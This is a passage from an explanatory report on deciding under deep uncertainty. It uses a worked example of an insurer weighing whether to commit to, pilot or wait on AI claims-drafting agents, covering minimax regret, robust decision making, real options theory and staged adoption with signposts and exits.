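**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret* is the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option for that future would have yielded. If Fast arrives, Stage yields £8 million and Commit would have yielded £12 million, so Stage's regret is £4 million. Stage's largest regret is the smallest of the options, so the insurer again picks Stage.

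| Regret, £ million | Slow | Steady | Fast | Withdrawn | Largest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Commit** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Stage** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

**Satisficing** means setting a standard and counting the futures in which each option meets it. If the standard is to lose no more than £1 million, Stage and Wait meet it in all four futures, and Commit meets it in two. If the standard is to gain at least £3 million, Commit and Stage each meet it in two futures, and Wait meets it in one. RDM analysts often apply a standard to regret instead. Stage comes within £1 million of the best option in three futures, while Commit and Wait each do so in two.

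The rules give different answers because they ignore different things. Under maximin, the insurer would wait even if Stage could earn £800 million in Fast, because the rule ignores gains. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes such decisions as often too conservative. Equal weighting uses every figure in the table, but it assigns a 25% chance to losing the supplier's model, which few people at the insurer would defend. Minimax regret counts a missed gain the same as an equal loss. A finance director might reasonably mind Commit's £8 million regret in Withdrawn, which is money the insurer has spent, more than Wait's £8 million regret in Fast, which is money it never had.

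An insurer can also combine averaging with minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, averages over the uncertain numbers within each economic model. It then applies minimax regret across the rival models, because there is no strong consensus on the probability that each is right. The insurer could likewise average over the measured error rate on windscreen claims and use minimax regret for the pace of AI progress, which it can't measure.

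Commit and Wait are each the best option in two futures, and Stage is best in none. But Stage is within £1 million of the best option in three futures, more than either Commit or Wait. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar comparison between voting for one option and approving several, with rival probability distributions as the voters, to explain why someone might prefer an option that is good enough in many cases to one that is best in the most cases.

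### Do these rules really avoid probabilities?

Suppose the head of technology asks for a fifth column, Very Fast, in which Commit yields £20 million, Stage £12 million and Wait £7 million. Wait's largest regret rises to £13 million. Stage's rises from £4 million to £8 million, the same as Commit's, so minimax regret no longer separates the two. Equal weights now favours Commit, by £4.4 million to £4.2 million, and only maximin gives the same answer as before.

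The head of technology never had to argue that very fast progress was likely, only that nobody could rule it out. In an expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of that future would add only £0.08 million to the case for Commit over Stage. Minimax regret counts it in full once it is in the table, however unlikely it is. Choosing which futures to include therefore partly replaces assigning probabilities, and managers may not notice that they are making this choice.

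Averages and counts also depend on how finely the insurer divides its futures. If it split Fast into three columns, according to which company's models were in the lead, and gave all three the same figures, weighting the columns equally would favour Commit. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in government in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Of the 15 scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

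Simulating a thousand futures leaves the problem in place and makes it harder to see, because someone still has to set a range for each uncertain factor. Analysts also often treat all values in a range as equally likely and the factors as independent. Quinn and colleagues tested the effect of such choices for the Colorado River Basin in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020). They generated futures in four ways: around recent history, from climate projections, from reconstructions of the distant past, and across a wide range that spanned the other three. The choice affected which factors seemed most important and which water users seemed most robust. The insurer's factors are probably not independent. Complex injury claims may be both the ones that agents get wrong most often and the ones where mistakes cost most, so sampling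 error rates and error costs separately would make Commit look safer than it is.

Mogensen and Thorstad generalise the objection. To say that a plan succeeds in "more" futures than another, analysts need some measure of how large a set of futures is. Exactly one future will come true, so this measure behaves like a probability distribution. They think analysts might avoid this problem by comparing plans across many probability distributions instead of across futures. If the evidence is so poor that no single distribution is correct, a measure over the distributions is not a probability of each being the correct one. But they doubt how far this helps, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. This defence isn't available when analysts count futures directly, as they usually do in RDM.

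Minimax regret escapes that objection because it doesn't count futures, but its results depend on which options are in the table. Suppose a consultant proposes rebuilding the whole company around agents, which would yield −12, 4, 18 and −15 across the original four futures. The insurer would reject this because the rebuild's largest regret is £15 million, but adding it to the table changes the insurer's choice from Stage to Commit. The rebuild's £18 million in Fast raises Stage's regret there to £10 million, while Commit's largest regret stays at £8 million.

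For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, such as losing no more than £1 million, which stays the same whatever a consultant proposes. RDM's developers have defended regret by arguing that managers want to avoid decisions that look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Managers who must answer to a board have good reason to worry about this, but a fixed standard seems better suited to an insurer that mainly fears a loss it could not absorb.

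### How defenders reply

Defenders can concede much of this, because most don't promise to do without probabilities altogether. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), a commentary from the field's professional society, explains that analysts start by treating futures as equally likely and judge their likelihood later, with the people affected. It also accepts that this starting point may not be neutral. By waiting, people have far fewer probabilities to judge. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what managers would have to believe to reject one plan and choose another. This resembles calculating a break-even probability, except that analysts first search for the uncertainties that matter.

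In one example, from 2007, the US Congress was considering whether to renew a law under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND tested the law under thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners afterwards. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing. Under almost any other assumption, the law saved taxpayers money. A forecast of terrorism could not have revealed the agencies' mistake, because it was about what Congress would do after an attack.

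The insurer can treat the Very Fast column in the same way. If it treats the original four futures as equally likely, Commit has a higher expected value than Stage only when the chance of very fast progress is above about 18%. The head of technology would then have to argue that very fast progress is that likely, not just that it is possible.

The second reply is that the choice of futures may matter less than it seems. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, used a standard test problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake. Different sets of futures produced very different robustness scores but had relatively little effect on the ranking of the options. The insurer's ranking does change when it adds one column, so it can't assume its own result is as stable. It can check by adding and removing futures.

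Forecasts can also help to decide which futures to include in the table. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single estimates to optimise around. An insurer that followed this advice would include Very Fast if several well-informed forecasters took it seriously, but not if only a vendor did.

The defence is most convincing when RDM is used to find weak points and focus an argument. Helgeson sees this as the main contribution of such methods, because they help people structure a decision, which standard decision theory mostly treats as already done. It is much harder to defend the claim that an organisation can choose between plans without any view of how likely the futures are.

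### Applications to AI

Applications to AI have mostly concerned public policy. In an early one, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how safe automated vehicles should be before companies could sell them. They simulated 500 futures to compare selling the vehicles once they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the near term in most. In one pair of scenarios, cars that were 10% safer than the average driver went on sale in 2020 and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070, while nearly perfect cars introduced in 2040 saved 580,000.

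If one plan does better in every future, an organisation can choose it without knowing which future is likely. But agreement across 500 futures means little if all of them omit an event that would reverse the result. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe vehicle, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right answer probably lay between the two policies. The case for early introduction also relied on cars improving as they drove more miles. The insurer's agents would not automatically improve by handling more claims, although its staff might get better at using them.

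Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of RDM to government preparation for AI crises without using a simulation. They consider four threats: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. For each threat they define three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then judge whether each government capability would be applicable, available in time and necessary in each scenario, and rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

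The researchers do not weight the scenarios. They apply several decision rules to the same ratings, and mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries rank near the top under most of them. The exception is a rule that counts a capability only in scenarios where it could stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualifies in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use ranks first with 32%. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and the researchers attach little importance to the ranking itself. If the pattern held with more raters, a government could start on the capabilities that do well under most rules before agreeing on how cautious to be.

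Larger simulations of AI policy are still uncommon. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes existing AI scenarios as much more illustrative than comprehensive. Language models may make it cheaper to produce many scenarios. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) reports using generative AI to rewrite and evaluate more scenarios than would otherwise have been affordable. However, scenarios generated by a single model could all share the same omissions.

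*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to the insurer's problem. It tests a rule for how much decision authority an organisation should give to AI, using simulated systems that are degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. The rule reduced the AI's authority when evidence about its performance worsened and could restore it when the evidence improved. The rule is Bayesian, so it relies on probabilities, which RDM tries to postpone assigning. But the insurer could likewise test its own approval rules against an agent that gets worse as well as one that gets better.

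### What a firm can do with a spreadsheet

Few insurers would build a simulation for a decision like this, but a spreadsheet is enough for a small version of the method. Suppose the insurer writes the three-year gain from Commit as

net gain = claims × (saving per claim − extra error rate × cost per error) − integration cost

The extra error rate is the share of claims in which the agents cause a wrong payment that the adjusters miss. Take 600,000 claims over three years, a saving of £25 per claim and an integration cost of £9 million. These figures are separate from the four-future table and serve only to show the method. Three values for each of the other two inputs give nine futures, with the net gain in £ million:

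| Extra error rate | £300 per error | £600 per error | £1,200 per error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| 2% | 2.4 | −1.2 | −8.4 |

Commit loses money in three of the nine futures, all of which have errors that are both frequent and expensive. The rule "at least 1% extra errors and at least £600 per error" fits four futures, including all three failures, so its coverage is 100% and its density is 75%. Raising the second condition to £1,200 increases density to 100% but reduces coverage to 67%.

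The insurer can then revise the plan to keep agents away from the claims where errors cost the most. Suppose these are a tenth of all claims, mainly complex injuries, and excluding them halves the average cost per error. With 540,000 claims, the same integration cost and error costs of £150, £300 and £600, the revised plan loses money in only one future, and the largest loss falls from £8.4 million to £2.0 million. The gain when everything goes well also falls, from £5.1 million to £4.1 million. The managers can debate whether the smaller losses justify the smaller gain without first agreeing on how quickly AI will improve.

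With six uncertain inputs at three values each, the spreadsheet would have 729 rows, few enough for an analyst to sort and filter. The head of technology and the head of claims should each choose some of the ranges, and the insurer should check whether its preferred plan still works under both sets. For effects with no sensible formula, such as the effect on staff morale, the insurer can use yes-or-no ratings like those of Mengesha and colleagues.

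The insurer should also design plans for more than one future. Eker and Kwakkel note that analysts who look for good plans under a single reference scenario can miss plans that would do nearly as well there and much better elsewhere. In their test, also on the lake problem, searching under several scenarios produced more robust plans and a wider choice of trade-offs. An insurer planning only for Steady would have little reason to pay for software that can switch between two suppliers' models. If it also planned for Withdrawn, it would probably consider such software early on.

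## Real options: when to wait, pilot or commit

An insurer that pays for software able to switch between two suppliers' models is buying the chance to change its mind later. Robust decision making gives the insurer a reason to consider the purchase, and real options theory is an attempt to work out how much to pay. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later at a known cost after learning more. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, credit the term to Stewart Myers, who applied the theory of financial options to business assets in 1977. The holder of a financial option can buy a share at a fixed price, and lets the option lapse if the share is worth less than that. People who use real options theory still need probabilities, but when they value a plan, they include the value of the decisions it leaves open.

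### When a profitable project is worth delaying

The economist Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), explains the idea with a widget factory. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today. A firm that builds now can therefore expect to gain $300, so it should build, according to the rule business schools usually teach.

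A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price rises, in which case it pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650. The price rises half the time, so waiting is worth $386 today, $86 more than building now. Delay by itself costs the firm about $27, because it would collect the same expected gain a year later. But if the price falls, the factory would be worth only $550, less than the $800 it costs to build, and avoiding that loss is worth about $114 today.

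The result depends on the firm being unable to recover the $800 and still being able to build next year. If it could sell the factory for what it paid, or had to build today or never, the usual rule would be right. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income it would lose by waiting outweighs the protection waiting gives.

The insurer's table contains the same effect. With only the Slow and Fast columns, Commit has a positive expected value once the chance of Fast passes 33%, but it beats Wait only above 43%. At 40%, Commit is worth £1.2 million and Wait £1.6 million. An insurer that asked only whether full deployment was profitable would choose the worse of the two. (Stage, at £2.6 million, beats both.)

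Real options theory doesn't apply to spending that the insurer could easily stop. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) assigns no option value to a firm's use of off-the-shelf chatbots, because it creates no switching costs and does not restructure the business. The insurer can therefore give its adjusters a standalone chatbot without working through the theory, but needs the theory when deciding whether to rebuild the claims process.

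### How far value must exceed cost

In practice a firm can wait more than once, and the value of its project keeps moving. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a firm in this position should stop waiting. In the standard version, the project's value *V* grows at an average rate *μ* a year with volatility *σ*, which measures how widely its yearly changes vary. The firm discounts future money at a rate *r*, and the investment costs *I*. If the firm plans to invest when the value first reaches some higher level *V*\*, its option is worth

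(*V*\* − *I*) × (*V* / *V*\*)^*β*

The first part is the gain on the day the firm invests. The second part reduces that gain because the day may be far off or may never come. The number *β* is the positive root of

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *μβ* − *r* = 0

A higher target increases the first part and shrinks the second. The option is worth most at

*V*\* = *I* × *β* / (*β* − 1)

Since *β* is greater than 1, the project's value must exceed its cost by a margin before the firm invests. With *r* = 0.10 and *μ* = 0.025, which Tewari uses for illustration, the margin grows quickly with volatility:

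| Volatility *σ* | *β* | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| close to 0 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 2.11 | 1.90 |
| 0.3 | 1.73 | 2.37 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 2.95 |

McDonald and Siegel's own simulations led to a similar figure. For reasonable inputs, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Suppose the insurer's integration would cost £10 million and the finished system would be worth £15 million. Deploying now would gain £5 million. Waiting for the target is worth £5.5 million if volatility is 0.2, and £7.0 million if it is 0.4. The insurer should wait in both cases, but at the lower volatility the advantage is only £0.5 million, and a modest extra cost of delay could reverse it.

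In the first row of the table, the multiple is 1.33 even though volatility is almost zero, because a project whose value grows steadily may be worth starting later. An insurer that was certain how fast AI would improve could still have a reason to delay. This qualifies a common summary of the theory. Trigeorgis and Reuer, citing Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), write that waiting has no value without both uncertainty and irreversibility.

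### Deploy, pilot or wait

The threshold formula covers two choices, investing and waiting. Tewari's model adds a third, running a pilot. Tewari, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, may hold investments that the subject affects. Tewari describes the numbers below as illustrations, not estimates.

The model has two dates. The surplus in each period is still *A* × *k* × *m*: the importance of the task, times the firm's own capability, times the frontier it can use. The frontier is now *m* and will be *M* at the second date, when the firm can see it. Full deployment costs *I*, which the firm can't recover, and *δ* discounts the second period. The three payoffs are

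- Deploy: *Akm* − *I* + *δA*(*k* + *d*)[*m* + *ρ*(average *M* − *m*)]
- Wait: *δ* × average of max(*AkM* − *I*, 0)
- Pilot: −*p* + *δ* × average of max(*A*(*k* + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)

A firm that deploys pays the installation cost and starts earning immediately, and it raises its capability by *d* through running the system. The installed system can then use only a share *ρ* of later frontier AI progress without the firm paying the installation cost again. This share is called *upgrade capture*. It is low for a claims process written around the quirks of one model, and high for one in which the insurer can replace the model and keep the rest.

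A firm that waits pays nothing, sees the new frontier and deploys only if that is profitable. A firm that runs a pilot pays *p*, earns nothing yet and raises its capability by *ℓ*. It then has the same choice as the firm that waited.

The published example sets *A* = 1, *m* = 1, *k* = 0.8, *I* = 2, *δ* = 0.95, *d* = 0.2, *ℓ* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.12, with an expected frontier of 1.8. A firm that deploys earns 0.8 and pays 2, for an initial net loss of 1.2. Its capability then rises to 1.0. If upgrade capture is 0.2, its effective frontier next period is 1.16. This earns 1.102 after discounting, so the total is −0.098. Raising upgrade capture to 0.8 increases the effective frontier to 1.64 and the total to 0.358.

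Waiting is worth 0.014. A firm with capability 0.8 would deploy later only if the frontier passed 2.5, which has about a 5% chance under the example's assumptions. The pilot raises capability to 1.2, so deployment is worthwhile once the frontier passes 1.67, which has about a 57% chance. The pilot is worth 0.237 before subtracting its cost and 0.117 after. The firm should therefore run a pilot if its upgrade capture would be 0.2 and deploy if it would be 0.8. The two plans are worth the same at an upgrade capture of about 0.48.

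### Why faster progress can delay deployment

In the model, faster progress can favour waiting, even though better models make AI more valuable. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". The effect depends on upgrade capture, because a firm that deploys today gets only a share *ρ* of any extra progress, while a firm that deploys later gets all of it. The next table applies the formulas to three expected frontiers, with everything else unchanged.

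| Expected frontier | Deploy, *ρ* = 0.2 | Deploy, *ρ* = 0.8 | Pilot | Wait | Upgrade capture needed to deploy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4 | −0.174 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 0.73 |

As the expected frontier rises from 1.8 to 2.4, deploying with low upgrade capture becomes profitable but falls further behind the pilot. The upgrade capture needed to justify deploying now, shown in the last column, first falls and then rises. Moderate progress helps a portable system because it can capture more improvement. Rapid progress helps the pilot even more, so the firm needs a more portable system to justify deploying now. Tewari found this pattern in numerical examples and does not claim that it always holds.

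Uncertainty about the frontier also raises the value of waiting and of running a pilot. If the firm knew that the frontier would be exactly 1.8, waiting would be worth nothing, because deployment would bring in 1.44 and cost 2, and the pilot would be worth 0.032. If the frontier were equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.6, the average would still be 1.8, but waiting would be worth 0.038 and the pilot 0.412. The value of deploying now would not change, because a firm that has already deployed takes the bad outcome along with the good one.

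The insurer's table leaves out upgrade capture, and Commit's £12 million in Fast depends heavily on it. Suppose the £12 million assumes that the installed system can use every improvement. With no upgrade capture, the insurer would still be running today's agents when better ones were available, and it would lose £6 million, as it does in Slow. If the payoff rises linearly between these extremes, Commit beats Stage in Fast only when upgrade capture exceeds 78%. At 90% capture, the insurer needs a 69% chance of Fast to prefer Commit, compared with 56% in the original table. At 80%, it needs a 93% chance. The contract and the software design could therefore matter as much to this decision as the forecast.

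### What a pilot has to teach

A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns from it raises the value of its later choice by more than the pilot costs. In the example, the learning is worth 0.223, so a pilot is worth running at a cost of 0.12 but not at 0.25. The number of users and how polished the demonstration looks are not part of the calculation.

What the insurer learns from its pilot also has to stay useful when the model changes. If it spends the pilot rewording instructions until one version of one agent works well, it may have to start again when the supplier replaces that version. A set of 2,000 past claims with agreed correct decisions would be more useful in the long run, because the insurer could test any future agent on it. The insurer could also keep using what it learns about which claims need human judgement, whether its policy records are machine-readable,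 and whether adjusters still check drafts carefully after the first month. Tewari recommends designing pilots to answer questions like these.

In the insurer's table, Stage gains £8 million in the Fast future and Wait gains £4 million. If the insurer learned nothing of lasting use from the pilot and deployed no earlier because of it, Stage would be worse than Wait in all four futures by the £1 million cost of the pilot.

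The published example favours the pilot by assuming that it raises capability by 0.4 and full deployment by only 0.2. Tewari remarks, however, that a firm may learn more from deployment because it meets real production conditions. If a pilot also raised capability by only 0.2, its value would fall from 0.117 to −0.045. A firm with low upgrade capture should then wait, and one with upgrade capture above about 0.35 should deploy. "Pilot early, commit late" is therefore sound advice only for firms that learn a lot from their pilots, and the model contains no evidence about how many do.

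Whether to pilot or wait also depends on the source of the uncertainty. In later work on the cost of building nuclear power plants, Pindyck separates technical uncertainty, which a firm can resolve only by doing the work, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which lies outside the project. Technical uncertainty can make it worth starting early, while price uncertainty can make it worth waiting. Whether an agent can handle the insurer's thirty-year-old policy wordings is a technical uncertainty, which favours a pilot.

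*Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) explains that an early investment is necessary only where later opportunities depend on it, and that otherwise a firm can react as information arrives. If the insurer could hire a consultant in 2028 who had learned everything from other insurers' pilots, it would have little reason to pay for its own.

### Earlier work on successive technologies

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg noted in 1976 that a manager who expects a breakthrough may delay buying, because a firm can rarely recover money spent on a technology too early. Grenadier and Weiss (1997) modelled this problem in *Investment in technological innovations*. In their model, firms cannot predict when new versions will arrive or how profitable they will be, and firms that adopt one version learn to make better use of the next.

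It yields four strategies. A firm can adopt every version, skip one and adopt the next, adopt one and keep it, or wait until a new version arrives and then buy the old one. An insurer with simple claims, for example, might do well to buy last year's agent at a lower price, though people discussing AI tend to assume that a firm that waits will want the newest model. The learning effect favours adopting sooner, and can make it sensible to adopt a version that the firm expects to replace.

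Robert Fichman's *Real Options and IT Platform Adoption* (2004) examines when a firm should lead rather than follow in adopting an emerging technology. It combines 12 factors that affect a new platform's option value, drawn from research on technology strategy, organisational learning, bandwagons and how firms adapt technology to their needs. Tewari's model covers learning through *ℓ* and *d*, and part of adaptation through *ρ*, but it omits bandwagons. If most insurers adopt one supplier's agents, that supplier may attract more trained staff and compatible software, and a portable system built around a less popular supplier would miss out on both.

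### Can a firm know the volatility?

The formula requires a figure for volatility, *σ*. Traders can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but nobody has a price history for AI agents that draft claims decisions. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, use Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty to argue that real options suit risk, and that uncertainty makes it very hard to specify the averages and variances the theory needs.

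A rough estimate of volatility does surprisingly little harm to the decision to invest. Suppose the insurer knows only that volatility is between 0.2 and 0.4, and invests once the system is worth 2.4 times its cost. This rule keeps 95% of the option's value if volatility is 0.2 and 98% if it is 0.4. McDonald (1997), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, tested simple rules more widely. In one case the best multiple was 1.63, and anything from 1.35 to 2.12 kept at least 90% of the value. Investing as soon as value equalled cost was the worst choice, and waiting too long usually lost less value than investing too soon. McDonald also tested a project whose value could suddenly drop to zero, which resembles the insurer's Withdrawn future. Across the cases, the rules generally kept at least half of the option's value and often as much as 90%.

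These results hold in models that assume the firm always knows what the project is currently worth. The holder of a share option can look up the share price, but the insurer has to estimate the value of agent-drafted claims from a trial, and an error in that estimate could easily matter more than an error in *σ*.

Kurz and colleagues break a firm's adoption of AI into milestones, such as redesigning a workflow or getting a regulator's approval, and derive a probability for each from experts' structured comparisons instead of using a single volatility figure. Two analysts who disagree can then find the milestone on which they differ. Kurz and colleagues have demonstrated the method once, on an energy software company, and do not present this as validation. The method also relies on expert probabilities, which forecasters already struggle to agree on.

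McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reject the premise that firms can use real options theory only when they know the probabilities. If that were true, they argue, firms would hardly need the theory, because conventional analysis would do. In their view, much of its appeal is as a way of reasoning under uncertainty, in which firms invest in stages and keep costs low until the main questions have answers. This is a reasonable case for using real options as a way of thinking, but it does not justify highly precise valuations.

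### Waiting for ever

In a model with two dates, an insurer can wait only until the second. Real insurers face the same choice again a year later, with another new AI model on the way. Tewari acknowledges that two periods cannot represent a long series of upgrades and pilots.

A firm that applied the two-period model afresh each year could keep running pilots and never deploy. In the example, suppose the firm with upgrade capture of 0.2 has run the pilot, the frontier has reached 1.8 as expected, and the firm's capability is now 1.2. If the firm expects the frontier to grow by the same proportion again, deploying is worth 2.94 and a second pilot 2.90. If it expects the frontier to double, deploying is worth 3.03 and a second pilot 3.45. The calculation assumes that the firm would learn as much from a second pilot as from the first, which is unlikely, and lower returns to later pilots would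 eventually lead it to stop running them.

The continuous-time formula gives a definite point at which to stop waiting, but that point depends on how quickly the project's value grows. With volatility of 0.2 and a discount rate of 10%, a firm should invest once the project is worth 1.90 times its cost if its value grows by 2.5% a year, and 6.2 times its cost if it grows by 8%. If growth is 10% or more, there is no threshold and the firm should never invest. Using the recent pace of AI progress as the growth rate would give this result.

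The absurd result comes from assuming that the opportunity lasts for ever and that its value keeps growing at the same rate, neither of which is true for an insurer. Progress may slow, and once every insurer has similar agents, much of the gain may go to policyholders through lower premiums. The insurer's table avoids this result by fixing a three-year period, so each year of delay uses up a third of the time in which the system could earn money. An insurer that prefers the formula should at least give its option an expiry date.

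### Rivals and the price of portability

Tewari's model represents competition as a fixed charge on delay. If the example firm lost 0.10 in business by running a pilot instead of deploying, the pilot would be worth 0.017, and the upgrade capture needed for deployment would fall from 0.48 to 0.35. The charge does not depend on what rivals do, although in reality each insurer's best timing may depend on its rivals' timing.

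Trigeorgis and Reuer distinguish options that belong to one firm from those that many firms share. The owner of a patent can wait safely. When several firms could enter the same market, one firm's entry makes waiting less valuable for the others, and the threat of this can lead firms to commit early. Access to AI agents is a shared option, since any rival can buy the same model on the same day. But the insurer's knowledge of its own claims is not shared, so competition may weaken the case for waiting more than it weakens the case for a pilot.

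Researchers have combined real options with game theory to model rivals properly, but Adner and Levinthal report that the results are very sensitive to assumptions that firms can't assess accurately for many important opportunities. A fixed charge for delay is crude, but the insurer can vary it and see when its choice changes. The size of the charge should be based on evidence of what delay has actually cost firms.

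Upgrade capture, by contrast, costs nothing in the model. Tewari concedes that real portability can add expense, delay and complexity, and that a firm should buy it only if it adds more value than it costs. In the example, raising upgrade capture from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the value of deploying by 0.456, but at 0.2 the insurer would have run the pilot instead, worth 0.117. Portability therefore improves its position by only 0.241, or 12% of the integration cost, and it should pay no more than that. This limit is only as reliable as the insurer's guess at *ρ*, which depends on data formats, contracts and staff habits as well as software.

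### Pilots that nobody stops

The insurer's figures for Stage depend on someone ending a pilot that goes badly. Adner and Levinthal doubt that organisations can rely on this. In their view, making a series of small payments gives a firm no more flexibility than making one large payment unless it can actually stop paying.

One logical obstacle is that a pilot can show that agents work on some task, but not that they will never work on any. If they fail on injury claims, the project's manager can propose trying property claims, a different supplier or another six months. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". It is worse for AI than for most technologies, because someone can always say that the next model will fix the problem, and will sometimes be right.

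Another obstacle is that executives and project managers have different things at stake. Adner and Levinthal contrast executives who are "holding the option" with managers who are "being the option". A director with a dozen projects loses little when one closes, but that project's manager may lose a career, and also knows most about whether the project is working. At one technology company, staff kept a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for closure but repeatedly reprieved.

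Even a small chance that the insurer fails to stop the pilot can change its best choice. Suppose that in Slow there is a probability *q* that nobody ends the pilot and the insurer goes on to full deployment, losing £6 million on top of the £1 million it spent on the pilot. If Fast has a 25% chance, Stage is worth £1.25 million − £4.5 million × *q*, and Wait is better once *q* exceeds about 6%. If Fast has a 50% chance, Commit is better than Stage once *q* exceeds 17%. An insurer that seldom shuts projects down should therefore not assume that a pilot will limit its loss to £1 million.

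Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the project's scope, deadline and criteria for success before it starts. They acknowledge that this can mean losing unexpected discoveries. For example, an insurer that ends its drafting pilot on schedule may discard the discovery that agents are excellent at spotting missing documents, which nobody had thought to test. They therefore think real options theory suits well-specified investments, such as an overseas factory or a technology licence, better than open-ended exploration.

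McGrath and colleagues reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility, since a firm can also change a project's size or direction. They object that criteria fixed at the start leave out what managers learn later. They list other practices that help firms abandon projects, including publicly announced spending limits, regular reviews, and having a project evaluated by someone other than the person who began it.

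McGrath and colleagues give the example of a company that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places, assuming that millions of devices would be in use within three years. After advice from McGrath, the team started with small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it already was. The company later folded the work into an existing business unit and closed the separate venture. The case supports both sides of the argument. Low spending made it easier to change course, as McGrath and colleagues say, but the company redirected the project, which Adner and Levinthal think can keep a failing one alive. The account is also not independent, since McGrath advised the company.

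In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation. They seem to be right, because making it easier to stop conflicts with making it easier to follow up surprises, and better management reduces that conflict without removing it. In *Real Real Options*, Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2014) think the difficulty explains why so few firms use the formal theory. Standard calculations assume that managers have precise information and act on it, so they overstate the value firms can get from flexibility, and managers may have good reason to distrust the figures.

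The insurer could treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. It can define success in advance for the claims-drafting agents, so it can set strict limits there and count on the smaller loss. For open-ended exploration, it can set aside a modest budget that it expects to spend in full, and leave option value out of the calculation.

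## Staged adoption with triggers and exits

In *staged adoption*, an organisation takes a small step that it can undo, measures the result, and uses the result to choose the next step. If an insurer can define in advance what success means for its claims-drafting agents, it can base its whole adoption decision on that definition. The head of technology and the head of claims would need to agree on what the agents must achieve before they get more work, but not on how fast AI will improve. They could agree on that test even if one expects the agents to pass and the other expects them to fail.

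### From Collingridge to adaptive pathways

The case for small steps owes much to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct and then looking hard for mistakes, as he did not expect better forecasts to solve this dilemma. By that standard, having agents draft decisions for adjusters to check is a good first step, because the insurer can switch the agents off in an afternoon. Dismissing half the adjusters would be a bad first step because it is much harder to reverse.

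James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a similar idea into a procedure for the US Army called *assumption-based planning*, published in 1993. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime and would make the plan fail too. At the insurer, one such assumption is that adjusters will notice bad drafts. For each assumption, the planners choose a *signpost* (an early sign that it is failing), a shaping action to help keep it true, and a hedging action in case it fails anyway. The insurer could slip deliberate mistakes into some drafts and count how many the adjusters catch. It could also cap drafts per adjuster to help them notice mistakes, and have a second team check the largest payments in case they miss some.

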